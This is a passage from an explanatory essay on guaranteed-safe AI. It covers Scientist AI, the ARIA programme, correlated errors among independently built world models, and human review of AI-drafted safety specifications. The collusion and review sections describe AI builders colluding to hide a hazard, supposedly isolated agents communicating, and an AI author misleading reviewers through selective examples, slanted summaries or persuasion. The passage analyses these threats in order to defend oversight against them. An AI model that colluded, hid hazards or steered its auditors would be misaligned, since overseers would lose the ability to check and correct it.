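People can control what one AI passes to the next. A program can check a proof, and experts can examine a world model written as readable code. But if an AI passes on thousands of its own answers as training data, people can read every line and still miss a problem. Chen and colleagues forbade their agents to train the small models on output from the agents or from any more powerful model. They wanted any gain to reflect the method, but the rule also blocks one way a flawed AI might pass its flaws to the models it builds.

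### A scientist without goals

The systems discussed so far would be trusted because they are ignorant or weak. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and one of Dalrymple's co-authors, proposes starting with a system that could be very capable. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues call it "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would explain what it observes and answer questions, without pursuing goals in the world. One part would generate theories that account for the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both parts would include an explicit measure of uncertainty.

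Dalrymple and colleagues describe the mathematics of an earlier version, which estimates P(T | D), the probability of each theory T given data D. Exact calculation is usually impossible, so a neural network learns to approximate this probability, and the approximation should improve with more computing power.

A system that estimates P(T | D), the probability of a theory given the data, is attractive for bootstrapping because it would be good at modelling the world, which a narrow theorem prover can't do. It might also have less opportunity to slant a model. Once people fix the data and the starting probabilities of the theories, P(T | D) has one correct value, so an ideal system would have nothing left to choose. A real network only approximates that value, and its errors may be large where the data are thin. For example, if no severe storms are on record, conclusions about them depend heavily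 on the starting probabilities.

The system's lack of goals may also be fragile. If a user repeatedly asked it which action would most probably achieve some aim and carried out the answer, the two together would behave like an agent. Bengio and colleagues suggest a safer combination, in which the system estimates the probability that another AI's proposed action will cause harm. People would block the action if the estimate were too high, though this still requires a definition of harm.

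People would also need evidence that training had produced a system without goals, and the 2025 paper proposes research but reports no finished system to examine. Testing for goals has much the same weakness as testing for honesty, so the proposal replaces one hard-to-justify assumption about the AI writing the proof with another. The new assumption may be easier to justify, since developers would choose the training method to avoid creating goals, whereas they train today's agents to pursue them.

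### General models and the ARIA programme

Much of the most visible formal work in 2026 has not started from narrow systems. Philipp's agents, for example, ran on a general model. *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, a UA.News summary of an Ars Technica article, reports that Google DeepMind used AI agents in a four-week project to prove important security properties of the protocol behind the Signal messaging app. The agents also found known flaws in older versions. People gave input and reviewed the work at key stages, and the project covered only parts of the protocol.

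Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) notes that general models also help build their successors. So a chain of increasingly strong systems already exists, but it did not start with one that anyone had shown to be trustworthy. People who use these models for proofs rely on the checker, and on human review for whatever it doesn't cover.

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme moved in the same direction when it dropped its plan to fund specially adapted AI. In ARIA's interview, Dalrymple said that each frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He had come to think that ARIA would more likely than not choose none of the teams applying for the funding.

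He also described a loop in which general models replace the narrow prover. ARIA would release its tools freely, AI companies would use them to train models that write verified code, and the better models would make the tools more valuable. He expects a trusted proof checker to be harder to cheat than ordinary software tests. The checker is the fixed point of the induction, and nobody has to trust the first AI. But this training only improves proving, and doesn't reward a model for getting the inflow right.

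ARIA then dropped a planned second phase of work on physical systems. Ammann, who replaced Dalrymple as director, now focuses the programme on cybersecurity, and Dalrymple remains as technical adviser. Part of the original aim was to demonstrate a much safer way of giving people access to powerful AI than a general chat service. According to the programme's page, this aim assumed that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, which has proved wrong. Ammann also thinks timely international agreement on placing powerful AI behind verified "gatekeepers" has become less likely.

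As of October 2026, the £59 million programme is due to finish at the end of 2027. ARIA is accepting applications for a £20 million call in which three to six teams, with about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, will build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. Other experts will then try to break the software. Innovate UK Business Connect's notice *ARIA* gives the next deadline as 31 October.

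Cybersecurity suits the method because a program's behaviour is much easier to describe precisely than the weather, so proof checkers can cover more of the chain. The focus on cybersecurity also means the programme will produce less evidence about AI-written models of the physical world. Some earlier projects on physical systems continue. One team, led by the company HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described.

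Ammann's plans for AI assistance have also changed. In her 2026 plan, narrow assistants give way to a large fleet of AI agents, and a much smaller human team directs and audits them through software that highlights hidden assumptions and unusual cases. She continues to review whether the programme should assume that frontier models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030". If they don't, a checker will still reject their bad proofs, but the software may rely on AI to decide which assumptions the auditors see.

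## Comparing world models from independent builders

Developers who don't want to depend on one AI can ask several to model the same system independently. For the tank, an engineer might give the same description to three AI systems from different companies, prevent them from communicating, and have each write a world model. The engineer then requires a proof that the controller is safe in every model, and people investigate any disagreements between the models.

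Dalrymple and colleagues allow for this, because their definition of a guarantee permits a set of world models instead of just one. davidad's early sketch also relied on a family of models. A commenter who summarised it said the hope was that, whatever trick a hostile AI planned, some model would show the effects and the proof would fail.

### Why one good builder is enough

If one of the three models is a sound over-approximation, meaning it permits everything the real tank can do, then a controller that is safe in all three models is also safe in reality. This holds even if the other two builders were careless or dishonest, because their models can only add cases that the controller has to handle. Nobody needs to know which model is the sound one. If the majority decided instead, two bad builders could outvote a good one.

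However, the good model must be right about everything the proof depends on. Suppose model A allows 4 units a minute through the inlet pipe and leaves out the sewer, while model B allows 2 units through the inlet and 1 unit backing up through the drain. A drain that removes 4.5 units a minute is safe in both models. But if a storm sends 4 units through the inlet, as in A, and 1 unit up through the drain, as in B, the tank gains half a unit a minute until it overflows. Averaging the models wouldn't help, because every weighted average of A and B has a total inflow of at most 4 units a minute.

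For this reason the engineers need to examine the disagreements as well as the proofs. They can use a solver to find an event that one model permits and the other forbids. Here it might return "1 unit enters through the drain", and someone could inspect the sewer without trusting either builder. The engineers would then write a merged model that includes both hazards. A disagreement doesn't always mean that one of the models is unsound, since two sound models may have limits of different widths.

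The drawback is that the controller must satisfy the most pessimistic builder. If model C allows 40 units a minute, no affordable drain will pass, so C's builder alone can block the controller. Even honest builders can block a good controller by being too cautious. If each has an independent 20% chance of including an assumption that makes the proof impossible, the probability that at least one of three builders blocks the controller is 1 − 0.8³, or about 0.49. With ten builders it is about 0.89.

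Engineers who throw out the most extreme model may discard an honest one. If the dishonest builders of A and C both write "at most 2" and the honest builder of B writes "at most 4", B looks like the extreme one. It is safer to narrow a model only on evidence that comes from none of the builders, such as a measurement of the pipe.

### When some hazards are hard to see

The procedure fails if every builder leaves out the same hazard, because the proof then doesn't cover it in any model. If each of three builders misses a hazard with probability 0.099, and their misses are independent, all three miss it with probability 0.099³, or about 0.001.

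Now suppose that one hazard in ten is hard to see, like the backed-up sewer. Each builder misses a hard-to-see hazard with probability 0.9 and any other hazard with probability 0.01. Each builder's average miss rate is still 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.099. But all three miss a hazard with probability 0.1 × 0.9³ + 0.9 × 0.01³, or about 0.073, which is about 75 times as high as it would be if their misses were independent.

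| Number of builders | All miss, if misses are independent | All miss, if one hazard in ten is hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.099 | 0.099 |
| 2 | 0.0098 | 0.081 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.073 |
| 10 | About 1 in 10 billion | 0.035 |

With hard hazards, it would take 44 builders to match what three independent ones promise.

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee gave the general form of this calculation for computer programs in 1985. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen builder misses hazard x. The probability that two builders both miss a hazard is the average of θ² over all hazards, and

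**average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ**

The first term on the right is the value expected under independence, about 0.0098 in the example. The variance adds about 0.071, and it is zero only if every hazard is equally hard to see.

The builders in this model never communicate or otherwise affect each other's work, so their misses are correlated only because some hazards are harder to catch than others. Learning that one builder missed a hazard raises the probability that a second one did from 0.099 to 0.82, because the hazard is probably a hard one. Keeping the builders apart is therefore necessary, but it doesn't make their mistakes independent.

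Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller later extended the model to builders who use different methods. The variance becomes a covariance, which can be negative. Suppose one builder works from rainfall records and another from plumbing drawings, each finds a tenth of the hazards hard, and those tenths don't overlap. The probability that both miss a hazard is about 0.0019, a fifth of what it would be if their misses were independent. This is the best argument for choosing unlike builders, though it depends on their really finding different hazards hard.

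### Twenty-seven programs for one task

The best-known test of independence used human programmers. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write the same program, and the system runs every version and adopts the majority answer. Its supporters hoped that teams working separately would rarely fail on the same input. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this with 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine.

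Each student wrote a program to decide from simulated radar readings whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. They worked from the same specification, and the researchers told them not to discuss the project with each other. To enter the experiment, each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 yes-or-no results was wrong.

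Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs, given their individual failure rates. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255 such inputs, including two on which eight programs failed.

Distance didn't prevent shared mistakes, since every common fault in the preliminary analysis appeared at both universities. For example, the program had to check whether three points lay on a straight line, which is true if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot one of these angles. One such program failed 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

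A shared mistake doesn't always cause shared failures, though. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. That fault made programs fail together on only eight inputs. Conversely, Knight and Leveson later found that apparently unrelated faults could make programs fail on the same input. So to judge whether two world models are independent, a reviewer has to find out which hazards each one misses, and can't rely on the models looking different.

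The experiment drew heavy criticism, mostly from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and his former students. They objected that the student programmers' methods were casual, the testing was thin and the task was small. They also cited their own experiment with six programs, which had only one pair of identical faults among the 82 removed before acceptance.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had an average failure rate of 0.0007, better than any rate the UCLA group had published. They added that the six-program study had counted faults and never tested whether failures were independent. Its 64-page specification also prescribed so much of the design that the programs had little room to differ. Most importantly, a later NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities also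 rejected the hypothesis that failures were independent, even though it used a development method close to the one the critics recommended and had one of them on its team.

The objection about size is partly right. The programs were a few hundred lines long, and Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one problem they had studied. But a world model for a power grid would be much larger and harder to get right, and nothing suggests that independent builders would share fewer mistakes on it.

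Redundancy still helped in the Knight and Leveson experiment. The average failure rate fell from 0.0007 for one program to 0.00004 for a majority vote of three, roughly a seventeenfold improvement. Some engineers also use a second program as an alarm. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much, since the crew could land safely without it. People who compare world models use the second model as an alarm in the same way.

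### Do different language models make different mistakes?

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI programmers. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of coding tool, AI model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200-test screening, and 27 of those never failed in a million further tests.

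Failures among the remaining programs were still correlated. Two or more programs failed on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many of the failures occurred because the specification asked for the smallest circle containing three points, but many programs computed the circle passing through all three, which can be larger. Programs in all three languages and from several coding tools made this mistake.

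Majority votes of three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131. Ron and colleagues consider this strong evidence in favour of N-version programming. But much of the gain came from outvoting one bad program, which failed 10,469 times and accounts for more than half of the single-program average.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested 12 models on 224 programming problems. They compared the gain from a majority vote with the gain it would bring if the programs failed independently. Votes among three programs achieved 43% of that gain, and votes among five achieved 44%. When all the programs came from the same model, the share fell below 30%. Changing the instructions, even to ask for unconventional solutions, made almost no difference.

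Nogueira and colleagues also found that failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size. Independently built world models may likewise share more errors on edge cases such as severe storms.

The developer's name is only a rough guide to independence. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models on a multiple-choice test with three wrong options per question. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed about 2 percentage points more often than others. On a separate leaderboard with 349 models, sharing a company raised agreement by about 7 points and sharing a base architecture by about 8.

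Accuracy mattered more on the first leaderboard. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers about 13 percentage points more often. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although they knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. When both models were wrong, comparing their answers would almost never have revealed the error.

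More accurate models may make more similar mistakes because they fail only on hard questions, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, but it reports only slightly more similarity on harder questions. Overlapping training text is another plausible cause. Ron and colleagues list it as a likely influence on their results, but companies rarely publish their training data, and none of these studies measures its effect separately.

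Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to identify which pairs of models are more independent than others. They used a compression program, which shortens repeated patterns. If two texts compress to 100 kilobytes each and to 150 together, the distance between them is (150 − 100)/100 = 0.5. Texts that share more patterns have a smaller distance.

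Tieman and Markou applied this to answers that 38 models gave to open-ended prompts, after correcting for the mix of characters in each text. They then checked how often pairs of models gave the same wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement, the most similar pairs scored 0.167 and the most different pairs scored 0.086. Agreement barely depended on how far the answers differed in meaning. Choosing models by this measure might therefore halve the excess agreement, but it wouldn't remove it.

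Forecasting is closer to world modelling than multiple-choice tests are. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. If three forecasters' errors are equally large and correlate at 0.77, averaging the forecasts removes only about 15% of the error variance, compared with 67% if the errors were independent. Part of the correlation may be due to bad luck, since two good forecasters who both give a 90% chance to something that doesn't happen will err together. But this also happens to human forecasters, so it probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

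These results are stronger evidence against voting than against requiring a proof in every model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

If most of the world models are wrong, a vote among them discards the one that is right. A proof that must hold in every model has to address any hazard that even one builder includes. But at least one builder still has to think of the hazard. The builders have to think of the sewer themselves, without a list of options like the exam's, which always included the right answer.

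### Collusion

Builders might also collude to leave out a hazard. Unlike builders who make the same mistake, colluding builders would choose the omission that reviewers are least likely to notice, as a single dishonest author would. Even if tests show that builders rarely miss the same hazard, that is weak evidence that they wouldn't collude when it mattered.

In *Applying Superintelligence Without Collusion* (2022), Eric Drexler argued that developers can make collusion between AI systems fragile. If the systems differ in their training, knowledge and incentives, and have little opportunity to communicate, they will struggle to agree on a deception, and any one of them could expose the rest. His argument doesn't require a limit on their intelligence.

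Adding builders makes it harder to sustain an agreement to hide a hazard. Suppose a builder gains G if everyone stays silent about the omitted hazard, but receives a reward R if it reports the hazard. If each of the others independently stays silent with probability 0.9, the expected gain from silence is 0.81G for a builder with two partners and about 0.12G for one with twenty. In the larger group, any reward above about 0.12G would therefore be enough to break the agreement.

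davidad finds Drexler's argument convincing for large groups that developers have designed with care. He doesn't extend it to two systems playing an unconstrained game, such as a debate in front of a human judge. There he agrees with Yudkowsky that collusion becomes almost certain as the systems grow more capable. By that standard, a project with two or three AI builders gets little protection from Drexler's argument.

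The calculation also assumes that the builders decide independently. Twenty copies of one model would probably all reach the same decision, so the chance that every other builder stays silent would be nearer 0.9 than 0.12. Copies might not even need to communicate, because each could work out that the sewer was the safest thing to leave out and expect the others to do the same.

It is also hard to give builders an incentive to report hazards. Developers can offer a reward for reporting, but they don't know whether the AI wants it, or whether all the builders share some goal that matters more to them. Reporting also works only if people can confirm the report, which they can't easily do for a kind of storm that has never happened. And rewarding builders for every hazard the others missed would encourage them to invent some.

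Keeping the builders apart is difficult. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated with each other in July. Builders can also share information by design. In Philipp's study, the agents writing one proof checker read the theories behind the other, so he describes the two checkers as "not isolated".

### Evidence of independence

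A reviewer who receives three world models from supposedly independent builders should ask who developed each builder, what base model it uses, whether it was trained on another builder's output, and what data and instructions it received. If all three builders used the same file of hourly rainfall averages, their models will all miss whatever those averages hide. The reviewer should be as strict about independence as Wheeler was in requiring a second compiler unrelated to the suspect one.

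The models' independence also depends on who wrote the instructions. Knight and Leveson mention an earlier project in which researchers compared two independent specifications mathematically before any programming began, and so found mistakes in them. In another project, one person wrote three specifications in three different languages, so they were independent only in syntax. If one engineer briefs all the builders and forgets to mention the sewer connection, the models may all omit it.

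The reviewer should then ask for a direct measurement of how often the builders' models miss the same hazard. One way is to collect accidents that happened in similar systems after the builders' training data ended, describe each system as it was beforehand, and check whether each builder's model includes the hazard that caused the accident. Suppose there are 200 such accidents and each of three builders misses 20. If the misses were independent, the expected number of accidents missed by all three would be about 0.2. If all three miss the same 14, the joint miss rate is 7%, and the reviewer should use that figure to estimate *m*, the probability in the error budget that the world model is unsound.

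If they miss none together, the 3/n rule puts the 95% upper limit on the joint miss rate at 1.5%. Multiplying the separate rates would give 0.1%, but the developers would need about 3,000 accidents with no joint miss to justify that figure directly. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at extreme levels of reliability, and that subjective arguments are too weak to replace them. A case that multiplies three small probabilities therefore needs a reason for each multiplication.

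Reviewers should be wary of a common way to estimate how many hazards the builders have missed. If one builder finds *a* hazards, another finds *b*, and *c* are on both lists, the estimated total is *ab*/*c*. This works if the builders find hazards independently. But in the earlier example, with 1,000 hazards of which 100 are hard, each builder finds 901 on average and they share 883, so the estimate is 901 × 901/883, or about 919. The two lists together contain 919 different hazards, so a reviewer using this estimate would conclude that the builders had found everything, when they had missed 81.

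To check for collusion, the reviewer can ask for evidence that each builder worked on a separate machine with no network connection to the others, and submitted a final model before anyone compared them. The developers should keep the access logs somewhere the builders can't alter them. The reviewer should also ask to see every disagreement and how people settled it, because three long models with no disagreements are more likely to share a source than to be free of errors.

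The most useful extra builder may be one that isn't a language model, such as a team of hydrologists working from their own measurements. People also make the same mistakes as each other, as the 27 students did, and language models have learned from what hydrologists write. But a team that inspects the site can find the sewer even if nobody has written about it, and it has no obvious way or reason to conspire with the AI builders.

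## Having people approve the safety specification

Hydrologists may find the sewer that every AI builder missed, but hydrology can't settle whether a flooded road is worse than an overflowing tank. That depends on what people care about, so supporters of guaranteed safety want people to approve the safety specification, even if an AI drafts it. Nobody then has to trust the AI's view of harm, because the proof uses the definition of harm that people approved.

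On this reply, the AI is not the real author of a specification that people have approved. A solicitor can draft a will without deciding who inherits, as long as the client understands the will and agrees with it. If the client signs without understanding it, the solicitor may as well have decided. In the same way, the reply works only if the people who approve the specification understand it.

### Ratifying the tank's specification

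Suppose the tank's drain runs into a roadside channel that carries only 2 units of water a minute, but the controller releases 2.5. The specification forbids the tank's water level from reaching 92 but doesn't mention the drained water, so the proof is correct even though the road floods. Researchers have suggested most of the steps that could catch this omission, and a careful project might combine them as follows.

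Before any AI drafts a specification, people write down in ordinary language what they want and what they fear, so that the draft can't shape their wishes. For the tank they might write, "The tank must not overflow, and running it must not damage anyone's property." The draft should also be based on this statement, not on the system that has to satisfy it. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) describes a workflow in which a language model works out the expected conditions from the plain-language requirement alone before it uses the program. Someone who started from the tank's controller might write "the drain releases 2.5 units whenever the level is 90 or more", which the controller satisfies but which does nothing to protect the road.

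The AI then turns the statement into a formal draft, in this case that a level starting below 92 never reaches 92. The draft covers overflowing but omits damage to property, because the world model doesn't include any property. Reviewers can catch this with little effort by matching each sentence of the statement to a clause of the draft and asking about any sentence without a match.

Next, a program generates examples of what the draft allows and forbids. One allowed example is an hour of steady rain at 2 units a minute. The drain is open for four minutes in every five, and the level at the start of successive minutes is 91.5, 91, 90.5, 90 and 89.5, then 91.5 again. This looks fine if the printout lists only levels. If it also lists the water released, anyone who knows the road will see that the open drain releases 2.5 units a minute into a channel that can take only 2. Over the hour, 24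 units would spill onto the road. The examples should therefore show every quantity in the world model, including those the draft ignores.

A second author, working separately from the same statement, might also require that the drain never release more than 2 units in a minute. As with rival world models, the reviewers can use a solver to find cases where the two drafts disagree, such as a level of 90 with 2.5 units released. They then have to decide whether that much water may go down the channel, which is much easier than deciding whether a formula is right. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI to find such cases. But if both drafts leave out the road, the solver won't find a disagreement about it.

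Someone with no stake in the drafts should then try to describe a disaster that the drafts allow. It helps to start by asking people near the tank what they fear, rather than starting from the formula. The fire brigade might fear an empty tank. A controller that left the drain open forever would satisfy both drafts and leave the brigade without water, so the specification also needs a lower limit on the water level.

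This search can also expose conflicts between the things people want. With the road clause in place, the engineers can reduce the drain rate to 2 units a minute, and the tank proof still works because at most 2 units a minute come in under the assumed limit. But if they have also corrected the inflow limit to the true figure of 4, no controller can satisfy both clauses, because the level can rise from 90 to the brim in five minutes even with the drain fully open. People then have to pay for a larger channel or decide which harm to accept in the worst storms. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues mention a "rulebook" that ranks some rules above others. People have to choose that ranking before a proof can show that a car obeys it.

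The reviewers now approve the formal text, not a summary, and record who signed, which examples they saw and which objections they rejected. The text is then frozen. An AI that finds it unworkable may report the problem but not edit the text, the rule Philipp set for his agents. Any change goes through the whole procedure again.

### Can people read a formal specification?

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested whether people can tell a good specification from a bad one. They showed 62 adults a simple game of capture the flag on a grid and a specification in signal temporal logic, a language for stating how quantities must behave over time. For the tank, such a specification might require the level to stay below 92 between minutes 5 and 10. The participants judged whether every plan that met the specification would win the game for the blue team. They could answer that every such plan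 would win, that some would lose, or that no plan could meet the specification.

On average, participants judged 45% of their 30 cases correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would give 33%, but approving every specification without reading it would give about 50%, because half of them were valid.

Participants were usually right about valid specifications but usually wrong about those that allowed the blue team to lose, which is the more dangerous kind of error. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people stopped once they had found one winning plan and didn't look for losing ones. Participants who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Translating the formulas into English didn't significantly affect accuracy, although participants preferred the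 English.

Siu and colleagues don't apply their figure directly to real systems. The participants were new to the task, and a real panel would have more time, better tools and more to lose. On the other hand, the specifications contained at most 49 symbols, and nobody was trying to mislead the participants.

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, studied a simpler language, linear temporal logic, which adds words such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. They began the study after two of them saw a roboticist make a mistake while introducing the logic at a research talk, and nobody else in the audience seemed to notice. They asked people to translate short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas.

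| Participants | Wrong when reading a formula | Wrong when writing a formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers who had used the logic | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud | 24% | 47% |

When writing formulas, people most often left out "always". For the tank, "if the level is 90 or more, the drain is open" applies only to the first minute unless "always" comes before it. A tank that starts at 89 would satisfy the formula even if it later overflowed with the drain shut. When reading formulas, people often missed that "x until y" guarantees that y eventually happens. If a world model contained "the drain stays blocked until an engineer clears it", a reviewer might not notice the assumption that an engineer will eventually come.

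People read formulas more reliably than they write them, so it makes sense for an AI to draft the specification and people to review it. But even the researchers misread 15% of short formulas. At that rate, a reviewer would have about a 20% chance of understanding all the clauses in a specification with ten such formulas, assuming the errors are independent.

Examples should help, because judging one event is easier than judging every event that a formula allows. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the part of Greenman's data in which people judged single sequences of events, and found higher accuracy than in their own study. But Greenman's participants had some training and chose between two answers instead of three. They were also worse at recognising sequences that broke the formula than sequences that met it.

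### Reviews of AI-written specifications

The best evidence on AI-drafted specifications comes from programming exercises. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AuXSpec*, had AI models write specifications in Lean, a proof assistant like Isabelle, for 3,037 exercises. Experts then took 300 specifications that had passed automatic tests and review by AI judges, compared them part by part with the exercises' descriptions, and found errors in 21.

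Each specification came in two versions, one written for clarity and the other for running tests, with a proof that the two agreed. Nine of the errors were misunderstandings that appeared in both versions, so the proof did not expose them. Wang and colleagues then tried to prove that a program met each of the 300 specifications, which exposed one more error that the experts had missed. When they reviewed specifications written by models they had trained, every error was a missing restriction on the inputs. Such omissions are harder to notice than a wrong number, because nothing on the page looks odd.

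The experts found 21 of the 22 known errors, far better than the participants did in the capture-the-flag study, but nobody knows how many errors both checks missed. The experts also had a precise description of each exercise and a reference solution that produces the right answers, which reviewers of a harm specification would lack.

Other studies have asked people for their opinions of specifications. In *From Law to Gherkin* (2025), ten participants made 120 assessments of specifications that AI had drawn from food-safety regulations. The specifications described required behaviour in structured, ordinary language. Participants left 105 comments, 64 of which pointed to possible problems. Every participant raised at least three, so people do find objections when the text is easy to read. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 participants rated 70 pairs of programs and specifications, and they gave good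 marks to those from the new AI method. Neither study shows how many flaws the reviewers missed, and high ratings are weaker evidence when people lean towards approval.

### When the AI explains, selects and persuades

The circularity objection applies again if reviewers understand the specification only through the AI that wrote it. Since participants in the capture-the-flag study preferred English to formulas, reviewers will probably want an explanation, and the AI is the quickest source of one. It might summarise the tank's specification as "the water stays within safe limits at all times", which sounds as if it covers the road even if the specification does not. If reviewers give their approval based on that summary, the AI has decided what counts as harm.

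An explanation can mislead even when it is true. A 1% chance of a flood each year sounds small, but over 30 years it amounts to 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%, if the years are independent. An author could quote the yearly figure to encourage approval or the 30-year figure to encourage rejection.

The choice of examples can also mislead reviewers. Suppose one in 20 of the runs that the draft allows would flood the road. Sixty runs chosen at random would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of these. An author who picks the sixty can leave out every run that floods the road, and each example will still be accurate.

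An AI could also persuade reviewers to approve a specification. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people in Britain. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human persuader, usually for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved opinion 8.3 points further than a chat about an unrelated topic did. AI systems moved it 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity, and the AI raised donations by more than three times as much as professional canvassers did.

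The experts in this study were the rival persuaders, and the people being persuaded were ordinary online participants, so the study doesn't show that AI can talk experts out of their judgement. The topics were matters of opinion such as public policy, participants didn't know whether they were talking to an AI, and nobody reviewed a specification. A hydrologist with a rain gauge can resist a false claim about inflow much better than a voter can resist a one-sided case for a policy. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among participants who already knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0 among those who knew less.

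But deciding what counts as harm is partly a matter of opinion, so the study is more relevant to a road-flooding limit than to an inflow limit. Participants were also poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the worry that a misaligned AI might persuade the people auditing it, but didn't test it. Such an AI might not need to be very persuasive, since reviewers seem inclined to approve anyway.

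Two other results suggest practical defences. The AI's advantage over the best human group disappeared when it had to write messages of about 50 words and take about a minute and a half over each, as the debaters did. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute much of the advantage to the number of claims the AI could make. The AI's effect on opinions also fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. A project could therefore limit the author to short written answers and hold a second vote some months later. The delay would be acceptable for a tank, but much harder to impose on companies competing to release a product. They might not accept a vote that could undo months of work.

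### Making the review harder to steer

The easiest remedy is to take the choice of examples away from the author. If the world model is simple enough, an ordinary program can draw examples at random, using a starting number that the reviewers pick. A solver can add extreme cases, such as the most water the drain ever releases in a minute. For the tank this is 2.5 units, and the person responsible for the road needs to see only that number.

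Random examples usually miss rare storms, which is why the extremes matter. They also come from a world model that the author may have written. If that model leaves out the road's channel, the examples can show how much water goes down the drain but not that the road floods, so someone at the meeting still has to supply that knowledge.

For more complicated systems, a second AI might have to turn the plain-language intent into tests. *SpecGuardBench* (2026) measures how well four coding agents do this for software. The agents had to turn written specifications into checks that accept programs meeting the specification and reject programs violating it. On 291 tasks, they missed the violation in 18% to 35% of cases and rejected a correct program in 15% to 27%. The best agent got both right on 63% of the tasks. Such an AI could find flaws that reviewers had overlooked, but a project that relied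 on it to approve a draft would let many flaws through. False alarms are also a problem, because reviewers who have dismissed several may dismiss a correct warning too.

Siu and colleagues recommend showing people several specifications and asking which is valid, rather than asking whether a particular one is valid, so that reviewers can't simply say yes. A project could also plant flawed specifications among the real ones and count how many the reviewers catch.

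This count would tell developers how much an approval is worth. Suppose, with invented figures, that one draft in ten has a serious gap, and reviewers approve 90% of the sound drafts and half of the flawed ones. The probability that an approved draft has a gap is then

**0.1 × 0.5 / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 0.058**

If reviewers using better methods approved only a tenth of the flawed drafts, the figure would be about 0.012. Either number would be an upper limit on *s*, the probability in the error budget that the specification omits a harm that happens, because the specification can omit a harm only if it has a gap. But the measured rate at which reviewers approve flawed drafts would probably be too low, because people can plant only flaws they have thought of, and the most dangerous gaps are those that nobody has thought of.

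Shorter specifications also help, because there is less to misread. The reviewer who had a 20% chance of understanding all ten clauses would have about a 61% chance with only three. But a specification can be short because it rules out little. For example, "The level never reaches 92" allows the road to flood. Brevity is an advantage only after someone has searched for the disasters a specification allows, and that search tends to make it longer.

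A specification can also be deliberately stricter than people need. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss conservative conditions that are sufficient for safety but not necessary, such as requiring that an AI have no incentive to influence anything in the outside world. For the tank, the engineers could say that water may leave only by evaporating or through the channel, at no more than 2 units a minute. A list of permitted exits handles forgotten harms better than a list of forbidden ones, because it rules out draining into the neighbour's cellar even if the engineers have never heard of the cellar. However, some harmless designs will fail the specification, and in a severe storm every design may fail it. The world model must also represent all the exits, or the rule won't apply to the missing ones.

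These remedies mostly protect reviewers against mistakes and selective presentation. They don't help people who haven't decided what they want, or who disagree about it.

### Who may approve it

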